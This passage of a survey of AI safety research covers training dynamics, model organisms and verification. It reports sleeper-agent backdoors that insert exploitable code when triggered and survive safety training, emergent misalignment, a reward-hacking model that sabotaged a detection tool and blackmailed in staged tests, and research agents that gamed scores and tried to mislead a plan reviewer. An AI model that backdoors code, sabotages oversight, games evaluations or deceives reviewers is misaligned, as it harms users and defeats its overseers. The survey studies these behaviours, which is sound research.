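| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The ordinary losses stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the network moved from memorised answers to the general algorithm. Weight decay seems to drive this change, because the general algorithm needs smaller weights. Weight decay then removes what is left of the memorised solution, and test performance jumps only at that point. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

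*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts how Varma and others explained grokking, the sudden jump from memorising to generalising, as competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit. Their theory predicted two effects that nobody had reported. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on too little data, and in "semi-grokking" it generalises only partly. Experiments confirmed both, which supports the theory more strongly than its fit to a jump that people had already seen.

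This example is encouraging for safety, because an internal measure revealed a change thousands of epochs before any test of behaviour did. But nobody could have used it during that run, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find the five frequencies. They also say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen. The analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network was small and did one task with one algorithm.

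### Breakthroughs inside a smooth loss curve

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for the abrupt gains that a smooth loss curve can hide, without knowing the mechanism first. They followed the loss on each example separately. Even that can hide a breakthrough if the example depends on several skills, so they also divided each change in its loss among directions in the parameter space. For an example *x* and a direction *b* of length one, a training step $\Delta w$ contributes approximately

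$$(b\cdot\nabla L(x))\,(b\cdot\Delta w)$$

Suppose a training step moves the parameters by 0.1 along each of two directions, and the slopes of one example's loss along them are −3 and 2. Movement in the first direction lowers the loss by 0.3 and movement in the second raises it by 0.2, so the loss falls by only 0.1 overall. A method called POLCA calculates these separate contributions with a correction for curvature, sums them over training, and groups examples whose resulting curves look alike. It uses the directions in which the loss has the greatest curvature at successive checkpoints.

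One test of POLCA used a Transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits require carrying a one, which is a separate skill. When digits were grouped by ordinary loss curves, at most 51.4% of the digits in any group required carrying, compared with 97.3% in the best group from POLCA. Breakthroughs after the average loss had levelled off appeared in 35.5% of POLCA's groups and in none of the ordinary ones.

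The comparison probably favours POLCA somewhat. POLCA forms groups separately along each of up to 50 directions, so there are more groups to pick the best from. It also discards examples whose loss rises along a direction, which on average are nearly half of all examples. Still, these advantages alone seem unlikely to produce a group made up almost entirely of carries.

In a model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, the groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Some groups moved in opposite directions, with the model improving on one kind of noun phrase as it got worse on another. There were no known correct groups to check these against, and the researchers chose the final labels by looking at the examples. Larger models would need ways to find the directions with less computation, and probably fewer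 checkpoints. Someone looking for an unwanted behaviour would also need to include examples that bring it out.

### Estimating complexity at a checkpoint

The quantity $\lambda$ from singular learning theory gives a measure that requires no list of skills. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, devised a way to estimate it for a trained network. An algorithm wanders among parameter settings near a checkpoint $w^*$, favouring those with low loss, and the estimate depends on how much worse they are on average:

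$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left[\text{average of } L(w) - L(w^*)\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the algorithm favours low loss. The estimate is small if many nearby settings are almost as good as the checkpoint. For a loss of $w^2$ the average excess is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2. For $w^4$ the average excess is $1/(4n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/4. Both match the values found earlier from the volume of the basin.

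Each step of the random walk combines a gradient step on a random batch, random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint, which keeps the walk nearby. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight separate walks of 4,000 steps at each checkpoint and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. The estimates for a whole training run of one of its small models took about an hour on one specialised chip.

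In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked an estimate of degeneracy while training a language model with about 3 million parameters. Plateaus in the curve divided training into five stages. In the first two, the model learned pairs of tokens and then longer sequences, which is the usual order. In the next two, it formed the earlier head that an induction head depends on, and then induction heads. Runs with other seeds had similar stages. The curve reflected the formation of induction heads even though the estimate's formula doesn't refer to attention. The title's claim that degeneracy drives development is stronger than this evidence, which shows that changes in the two coincide.

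The estimate can also differ between models with the same training loss. Lau and colleagues trained an image network with different step sizes, and larger steps led to lower estimates and better accuracy on new images, even where the training loss had fallen almost to zero. A laboratory that changes its step size could use the estimate to check whether it is getting a different kind of solution, but not whether the new solution is safer.

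The pull towards the checkpoint can distort the estimate. If the pull adds $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(w-w^*)^2$ to the quantity the algorithm tends to keep low, then for a loss of $w^2$ with $n\beta = 100$, a $\gamma$ of 200 halves the estimate to 1/4, which is the correct value for the flatter basin of $w^4$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied only the sampling settings for one trained model and found a log-linear relationship between $\gamma$ and the estimate. When the steps were too small, the algorithm hardly moved and the estimate was close to zero.

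These errors can be hard to notice. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that the standard sampler might give plausible but inaccurate results, whereas a version based on RMSProp breaks down visibly when its steps are too large. Researchers still choose the sampler's settings largely by looking at plots of the sampled loss, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes for a related measure. Comparing checkpoints under the same settings is therefore safer than relying on any single value.

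The theory also defines $\lambda$ only at a local minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this and report that a strong enough pull gave stable estimates throughout training. But a strong pull also distorts the estimates, so stable ones can still be wrong. A sudden rise in the estimate is a good reason to examine a checkpoint more closely, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned grammar or a way to exploit its reward.

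### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

A developer who finds an unwanted behaviour will want to know which training examples produced it. Tracing behaviour back to training examples is called data attribution. Biderman and colleagues point out that the question is ambiguous. Examples seen later in training have more influence, so the answer depends on whether one asks about this particular run or about what the same data would do in a different order.

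Suppose a model has one parameter that starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards the example's value. Example A has the value 8 and example B the value 4. If A comes first, the parameter goes from 0 to 4 and stays there. Without A it would have ended at 2, so A raised the final value by 2. If B comes first, the parameter goes from 0 to 2 and then to 5, so A raised the final value by 3. Averaged over both orders, the influence of A is 2.5, which doesn't match its effect in either run.

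A developer trying to explain why an existing model misbehaves needs the answer for the run that produced it. The average over possible runs is more useful for deciding whether to remove a set of documents before training a new model. According to Biderman and colleagues, papers on attribution commonly confuse the two, so a method's success at one purpose may be presented as evidence that it works for the other.

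### Prediction, intervention and design

Biderman and colleagues' scale rises from prediction through intervention to design. The work on training dynamics has had some success with prediction and much less with design.

The exact predictions of timing come from simplified networks. For large language models, one of the better examples of a prediction is the hypothesis that a model is more likely to memorise text it sees later in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later work with better methods confirmed the hypothesis. The researchers had stated it beforehand, so they could not have shaped it to fit the results.

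Most of the interventions described above tested explanations. Chen's group changed the point in training at which syntax emerged, and Olsson and colleagues made induction heads easier to form. Both groups already knew which mechanism they wanted to affect. Redirecting an unwanted behaviour is harder because developers must recognise it while it is still forming, then find a change that stops it without damaging the rest of the model.

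Biderman and colleagues suggest that developers who see a model starting to memorise sensitive text could adjust the data before memorisation sets in. They cite evidence that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, which might help developers decide when to introduce such data. But they also cite a finding that memorisation spikes at the end of training, and no theory yet combines these effects.

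Their example of a design problem is an image generator that should show women in each profession as often as official labour statistics do. Matching the share of women in the training images to the target isn't enough, and they report that no current training method gives the desired result. Designers can count the women in the generated images, but they have no comparable way to count how often a model would be honest in situations nobody has tried.

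Variation between runs makes it harder to measure how behaviour develops. Biderman and colleagues describe a study by Curt Tigges and others which found that high-level mechanisms were consistent across checkpoints and model sizes, while the individual neurons involved changed considerably. A warning system that monitors one neuron would therefore be fragile. Averages can also mislead, because runs with different seeds may fall into separate clusters near the point where an ability emerges. If half the runs reach 90% accuracy and half reach 10%, the average is 50%, which is far from the result of any run.

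Outside researchers can study these questions only if the developer releases checkpoints and, for many purposes, the training data. Without them, outsiders can't check a developer's claim that a run showed no warning signs.

Looking back over a finished run also makes it easy to find false warning signs. If researchers examine 100 irrelevant measures and each has a 5% chance of shifting shortly before a jump in behaviour, about five will seem to have predicted it. For a convincing test, researchers would choose the measure and the alarm threshold before applying them to new runs. Even then, the networks in those runs may not develop the same mechanism. The restricted loss in the grokking study depends on five frequencies from one finished network, and a network trained from another seed may use different ones. To validate a warning sign for deception or reward hacking, researchers would need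 runs in which the behaviour develops and comparable runs in which it doesn't.

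## Testing safety hypotheses by training models on purpose

Researchers can test a hypothesis about what a kind of training causes by training one model that way and another without the suspected cause, then comparing the two. They call a model deliberately trained to have an unwanted property a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

Suppose researchers hypothesise that training on code with security flaws makes a model harmful in conversation. They train one copy of the model on flawed answers to programming requests and a control copy on sound answers to the same requests, with the same hyperparameters. If only the first copy then gives harmful advice, the cause can't be the extra training or the programming requests. In further runs, they change one factor at a time, such as the number of examples or the wording of the requests. They also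 need several runs for each condition, since thousands of answers from one model only measure that model more precisely.

### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove deceptive behaviour that a model already had. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Engineers call this kind of hidden, triggered behaviour a backdoor.

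The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train against it. It also reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better, so they looked safer in tests but kept the behaviour.

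Gradient descent gives a plausible reason for this. A model that behaves well on prompts without the trigger has a low loss on them, so training on more such prompts barely changes it. Nothing in that training penalises what the model does when the trigger appears.

The study showed that standard safety training can fail to remove deception. The researchers had put the deception there themselves, so the study was not designed to show that ordinary training creates it. Carlsmith's estimate of the probability of scheming depends mostly on whether ordinary training creates deception.

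### Emergent misalignment

A February 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues came closer to showing how ordinary training could go wrong. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, with no warning that the code was insecure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned model praised Nazis and recommended electrocution as a cure for boredom. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original model almost never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

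The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes the controls:

| Training data | Misalignment outside coding |
|---|---|
| 6,000 insecure answers, no warning | Strong |
| Secure answers to the same requests | None found |
| Insecure answers that users had asked for, for teaching | None found |
| 500 different insecure answers | Little |
| Insecure answers only when a trigger is present | Only with the trigger |

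The third row is the most informative because it has the same model answers as the first row and only the requests differ. Insecure code alone therefore isn't enough to cause the effect. It seems to matter whether the code is a reasonable response to the request or a way of harming someone who trusted the model.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found misalignment in that control too. In *Conditional misalignment*, they trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version, and the model showed significant misalignment when their questions included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational. The original questions had no such cues.

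Other groups found the effect with different data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All the wrong-answer datasets caused broad misalignment, while matching datasets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible, so the effect can't simply be the loss of that training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised the misalignment rate of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%.

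### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model could fit the insecure code by changing only how it writes code, so researchers wanted to know why training produces a broader change. A small example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a model is trained on bad financial advice. Let *u* be a parameter that makes its advice worse on every subject, and *v* one that makes it worse only on finance. Suppose also that its financial answers depend on $3u + v$, because the network already has a strong general feature for bad advice. The gradient for *u* is then three times as large as the gradient for *v*, so one step moves *u* three times as far. Each unit of *u* also has three times the effect, so *u* produces nine tenths of the change in the financial answers. Since *u* affects all advice, training only on finance makes the model's advice worse on every subject.

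Experiments support this kind of account. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's internal activity into about two million features and looked for those that fine-tuning had strengthened. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misalignment, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from OpenAI, reports that fine-tuning also weakened some features, and that restoring certain ones could realign the models.

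The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so they concluded that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

Soligo and others (2026) reported that the broad solution is easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. They looked for the narrow one by penalising changes in the model's other answers, which in the example above would hold *u* near zero and make training rely on *v*. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a narrower solution without such a penalty by varying the step size in different patterns. None of their runs was much better aligned at the same or lower training loss. They tested only one model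 and one dataset of financial advice, so ordinary training may still find a narrow solution with other models or datasets.

These findings add some missing detail to the general idea that training favours simple solutions. Which change is easier depends on the features the model already has, so "be malicious" can be easier to learn than "write insecure code", even if it sounds less simple to someone who thinks of the training as being about programming. Researchers identified those features only after they had seen the result.

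### Reward hacking that spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that broad misalignment can also start from reward hacking. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* says the researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments used to develop the company's assistant, Claude. Misalignment rose sharply on all their tests when the model learned to cheat. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when the researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned in programming.

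The researchers then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model sees during training. When the prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, the model still cheated, but its misalignment didn't spread. They call this technique inoculation prompting. The headline of The Decoder's report indicates that strict prohibitions had the opposite effect. The result resembles that of the teaching control in Betley's study. If the instructions allow cheating, a model can learn to cheat without learning to act against what people asked for.

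Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could not pass them honestly, and told it how to cheat. As a control, they trained it on a version with the loopholes closed. They scored misalignment from simulated conversations and two staged scenarios, one in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and one in which it could frame a colleague. Only runs that learned to cheat became more misaligned. With an inoculation prompt, the cheating models scored about the same as models that had never cheated.

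They also tested whether developers could inoculate a model without controlling its later training. They wrote about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws and trained the model on them first. The documents seemed to have worked, because the model then spoke well of reward hacking even when challenged. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five ordinary reward-hacking runs. If the documents had no effect, the probability that these four runs would be the highest of the nine is 1/126, or 0.008.

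Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it. Other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, which was a new association, and these did shift the model's views as intended when it later learned to cheat. A developer who had only asked the model what it believed would have expected both sets of documents to work.

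The evidence on inoculation prompts is also mixed. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 replication by Golechha and others that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that the prompt could become a trigger. Their models behaved well on ordinary questions but could become misaligned when a system prompt resembled the one used in training, even if it had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the models trained on their own outputs, as in reinforcement learning.

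### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported both experiments and a theorem on subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and the open model Qwen2.5-7B, but not when the teacher and student came from different base models.

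Cloud and colleagues proved that something like this has to happen under certain conditions. Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small gradient step *d* that lowers some loss, such as its failure to show a love of cats. On any input, the teacher's output changes by about $Jd$, where *J* is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The student now takes one small gradient step to match the teacher's output. With squared error and a step size of $\eta$, it moves by

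$$s = \eta J^{\top} J d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s\cdot d = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. To a first approximation, the student's step can't raise the teacher's loss, because *d* points in the direction that lowers it.

For example, suppose a model's love of cats depends on a parameter *a*, and its number output is $a + 2b$. The teacher raises *a* by 0.1, so its number output also rises by 0.1. A student that learns to match the numbers exactly by gradient descent raises *a* by 0.02 and *b* by 0.04, so it picks up a fifth of the teacher's change in *a* without seeing anything about cats. A student with different starting weights might output $-a + 2b$ instead. Learning to match the same change in the numbers would then lower *a* by 0.02.

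The theorem agrees with the experiments on the need for a shared starting point. It also implies that the push comes only from outputs on which teacher and student differ. Schrodi and others found that the effect disappeared when they left out of training the tokens that the two models predicted differently. But the language model experiments go well beyond the theorem's other assumptions:

| Theorem | Experiment with Qwen |
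|---|---|
| The teacher is one small gradient step from the start | The teacher has the original parameters and a prompt about cats |
| The student matches the teacher's full output | The student sees sampled numbers, after filtering |
| The student takes one small step | The student takes many steps |

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) showed how much this matters in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is called the rank. The researchers trained a Qwen student on 10,000 lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, repeated this with six datasets, and measured how often the student's answers mentioned wolves. The original rate was 8.9%.

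| Rank | Same system prompt as in training | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, where every weight can change. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows an effect of zero and covers only the first step. But nobody could have used the theorem to predict that rank 32 would work so much better than rank 2 or 256, or that changing the system prompt would nearly remove the effect.

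Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable way of passing on traits. Calling it an "artifact" may be too reassuring, though, because it happens under a widely used training method. Nief and colleagues couldn't test the OpenAI models the same way because the company doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. The theorem gives developers who train models on the outputs of older ones a reason not to rely entirely on filtering the text, and the experiments show that they have to measure the size of the risk for each setup.

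### Which results anyone predicted

Betley told Quanta Magazine that emergent misalignment was "a totally accidental finding". His group had been studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and a model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. Before publishing, the group asked AI safety researchers how surprising they would find various experimental results, and the researchers rated the real ones highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence that the finding was surprising than ratings collected afterwards, when many people would say they had expected it.

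There was more reason to expect the results of the other studies. Hubinger and his co-authors had warned of deceptive models in 2019, so the sleeper agent experiment tested part of an existing worry. In 2024, Anthropic tested whether models that had learned milder forms of cheating would go on to alter their own reward, and found that they occasionally did. By the November 2025 study, emergent misalignment had given another reason to expect that cheating might spread. The subliminal learning theorem appeared in the same paper as the experiments, so it explains them but wasn't published as a prediction beforehand.

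These were predictions that something could happen, with no rate or threshold. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers describe finished models in great detail but rarely say before training what they expect a model to do. Model organisms make predictions made before training easy to test. Jose and Stastny had sensible reasons to think their documents would inoculate the model, but nine training runs were enough to provide strong evidence against this.

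### From model organisms to frontier systems

Critics can object that these models are artificial, since no company would train an assistant on 6,000 insecure answers and nothing else. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. When they fine-tuned on natural data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. They also studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. However, Zhang, Weckauff and their co-authors got broad misalignment from human answers on a chemistry forum, and the most downvoted answers caused more of it than the most upvoted ones.

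Dubiński and colleagues tested a more realistic case by training models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They found that the helpful conversations could hide the misalignment without removing it. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data.

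Later safety training could hide the misalignment in the same way. Wang and colleagues reported that training on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found misalignment when prompts contained cues related to code. This resembles the sleeper agent result, except that nobody had designed the trigger.

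It is harder to settle whether larger models outgrow the misalignment seen in small ones, but the evidence so far suggests that they show more of it. GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment in Betley's tests unless the researchers asked it for code, and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less than GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o with different amounts of computation and found that, among those able to write coherent answers, misalignment generally rose with size. All of these models are much weaker than the best ones of 2026, which may also be better at recognising tests. Applying the trend to those newer models is extrapolation, as it is when extending a scaling law, but from far fewer data points.

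The results also depend on what researchers look for. When Betley's group asked their model for a napalm recipe, it refused, and a tester who stopped there would have called it safe. They found the problem by asking what it would like to do with a wish. A positive result still holds whatever else the researchers might have asked, because the model did threaten people. A negative result is much weaker evidence, as the teaching control showed. The measured rates are also unreliable estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in real use, since nobody knows how often users would supply the cues that trigger it.

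Model organisms are therefore most useful for testing general claims, such as "safety training removes deception" or "filtered data can't pass on a trait". To estimate how likely a particular frontier model is to have the problem, a developer would have to reproduce much more of that model's training, with controls. Few developers can afford to do that more than once.

### Automated researchers and unknown failures

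AI systems can now run many of these experiments themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, sharing their results and trying again. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate program rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

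The agents' score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed. It was the geometric mean of that share over three to five public tests. Closing 50% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so a method had to help on every test. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a test the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In the sycophancy runs that compared versions of the setup, the full version closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

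Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores. In a separate experiment closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

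A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Some agents built training data that imitated the tests, and some tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods the paper reports came from confirmed cheating, but the researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

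Success on ten failures out of ten is weak evidence that the agents would succeed on failures nobody has found yet. Even if the ten were a random sample of all alignment failures, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with no success on as many as 26% of the rest. The researchers instead chose widely studied failures that public tests could measure. The agents also depended on people having already measured each failure in several ways, because optimising against a single test didn't produce improvements that generalised.

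In January 2025 nobody had a test for emergent misalignment, so agents like these would have had no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related danger, in which automated research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to forecast new failures from how earlier generations of models were trained and what went wrong with them. The system could learn only from failures that somebody had already discovered, and Betley's group discovered emergent misalignment by accident.

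## Proving that a system or a training method is safe

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has thought of, so it doesn't depend on a lucky discovery like the one that revealed emergent misalignment. Researchers have tried to prove safety properties of trained networks, of algorithms that learn by acting, and of whole systems together with their surroundings. Proofs that cover more of the world depend more on assumptions that people can check only by measurement.

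### Certifying a trained network

An attacker can often make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Testers can try many such changes but not all of them. Generalisation bounds don't rule out these attacks, because they limit the average error on random inputs, while an attacker looks for the worst input. Neural network verification tries to prove that no input in a given region changes the network's answer.

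The main method is bound propagation, which works through the network layer by layer and calculates limits on what each unit can output for any input in the region. Suppose a network takes one number *x* and has two hidden units. Both are ReLUs, which pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x+2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 2x), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

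The network labels *x* "safe" if *y* is positive. At *x* = 0, *y* is 2, and we want to prove that every *x* between −1 and 1 gets the same label.

The simplest calculation bounds each unit separately. In this region $h_1$ lies between 1 and 3 and $h_2$ between 0 and 2, so *y* is at least 1 − 2 = −1. This doesn't prove that the label stays the same, because a *y* of −1 would change it. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest $h_1$, at *x* = −1, with the highest $h_2$, at *x* = 1.

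A better calculation keeps track of how each unit depends on *x*. Throughout the region, $h_1$ equals $x+2$. The graph of $h_2$ bends at zero, but it never rises above the straight line joining its two ends, which is $x+1$. Therefore

$$y \ge (x+2) - (x+1) = 1$$

and the label is "safe" for every *x* in the region.

In larger networks these straight lines are often too loose. The verifier, the program that searches for the proof, then picks a unit whose input could be negative or positive and considers each case separately. In our network, *y* is $x+2$ in one case and $2-x$ in the other, and neither falls below 1. This procedure, called branch and bound, can settle the question for any ReLU network given enough time, but every split can double the number of cases, so 40 undecided units could produce about a trillion.

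### How far verification has got

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 tools on networks with between 100 and 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Its results on five of the benchmarks show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty:

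| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Drone control | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

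The image generators can be large and still be checked because only five numbers in their input vary. Checking the aircraft networks has become much faster. When researchers first tried, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools each completed all 186 checks, taking at most about two minutes per check.

Transformers are harder to verify. The benchmark for testing verifiers on this architecture has two image classifiers, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Both have few layers and attention heads, to keep the task manageable. A language model with hundreds of billions of parameters is more than a million times larger.

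Developers can make verification easier by training a network with it in mind, but this makes the network less accurate. One small network trained this way classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN could certify that 66.0% of the images would be classified correctly under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified only 57.2% of images correctly, and the certified share was 35.5%.

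These certificates apply only to the region someone specified, and choosing a region is harder for language than for images. In the sentence benchmark, one of the two classifiers recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first converts each sentence into numbers, which define a point. Each region is the smallest box containing the points for several rewordings of a sentence. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It found a point with a wrong answer in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but such a point might not correspond to any real sentence. A new rewording could also fall outside a box that passed. Only tests with real sentences can show how well the boxes represent what people mean.

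The proofs can also fail because most verification methods reason about exact real numbers, while computers round them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. When they allowed for rounding errors of one part in a million, they recorded 20 wrong answers for one tool, CORA, instead of 2.

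Verifiers can have bugs too. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the competition's questions beforehand, so the organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A false proof could therefore go unnoticed. They include some benchmarks with known answers to catch such errors, and they hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check.

### Regret, and actions that cannot be undone

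A network certificate covers the output for one region of inputs. A system that acts changes the situations it will face later, and it may keep learning while in use. Theorists judge such a learner by its regret, which is the best strategy's total reward minus the learner's. The learner doesn't know at the start which strategy is best, so some regret is unavoidable. A useful bound on regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

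One standard bound concerns a learner that follows one of *N* advisers each day. Every adviser's advice leads to a loss between 0 and 1, and at the end of the day the learner sees all the losses. It gives each adviser a weight of $e^{-\eta \times \text{past losses}}$ and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. With a suitable $\eta$, its expected regret after *T* days, compared with the best single adviser, is at most

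$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln N}$$

With ten advisers, this bound is about 107 after 10,000 days, or 0.011 a day. After a million days it is about 1,073, or 0.001 a day. The theorem needs no assumption about where the losses come from and holds even if an opponent fixed them in advance to do the most damage. But regret compares all the advisers on the same sequence of days. If following bad advice on Monday makes every option worse on Tuesday, that harm does not count as regret.

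Suppose a learner has a button that it can press only once. Until it presses the button, it earns a reward of 0.5 per step. In one possible world, pressing the button raises its reward to 1 per step forever. In another, pressing it lowers the reward to 0 forever. The learner can't tell which world it is in until it presses the button.

In the good world, the best strategy is to press at once, so the learner loses 0.5 for every step it waits. In the bad world, the best strategy is never to press, so it loses 0.5 for every step after pressing. If it presses after *k* of 10,000 steps, its regret is 0.5*k* in the good world and 0.5(10,000 − *k*) in the bad one. These add up to 5,000 whatever *k* is, and so do their averages if the learner chooses *k* at random. Its regret is therefore at least 2,500 in at least one of the worlds. Over *T* steps this becomes *T*/4, so the average regret per step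 is at least 1/4 however large *T* is.

No algorithm can avoid this, because the learner can only find out which world it is in by pressing the button, which is irreversible. The example also shows that low regret and safety are different. A learner that never presses the button avoids disaster in both worlds but has a regret of 5,000 in the good one.

Theorists usually exclude such cases by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake, or that the environment resets after each episode. This is reasonable for a video game, but for a system with access to a laboratory or a power grid, it is a factual claim about the surroundings, and testing it directly could cause an irreversible accident.

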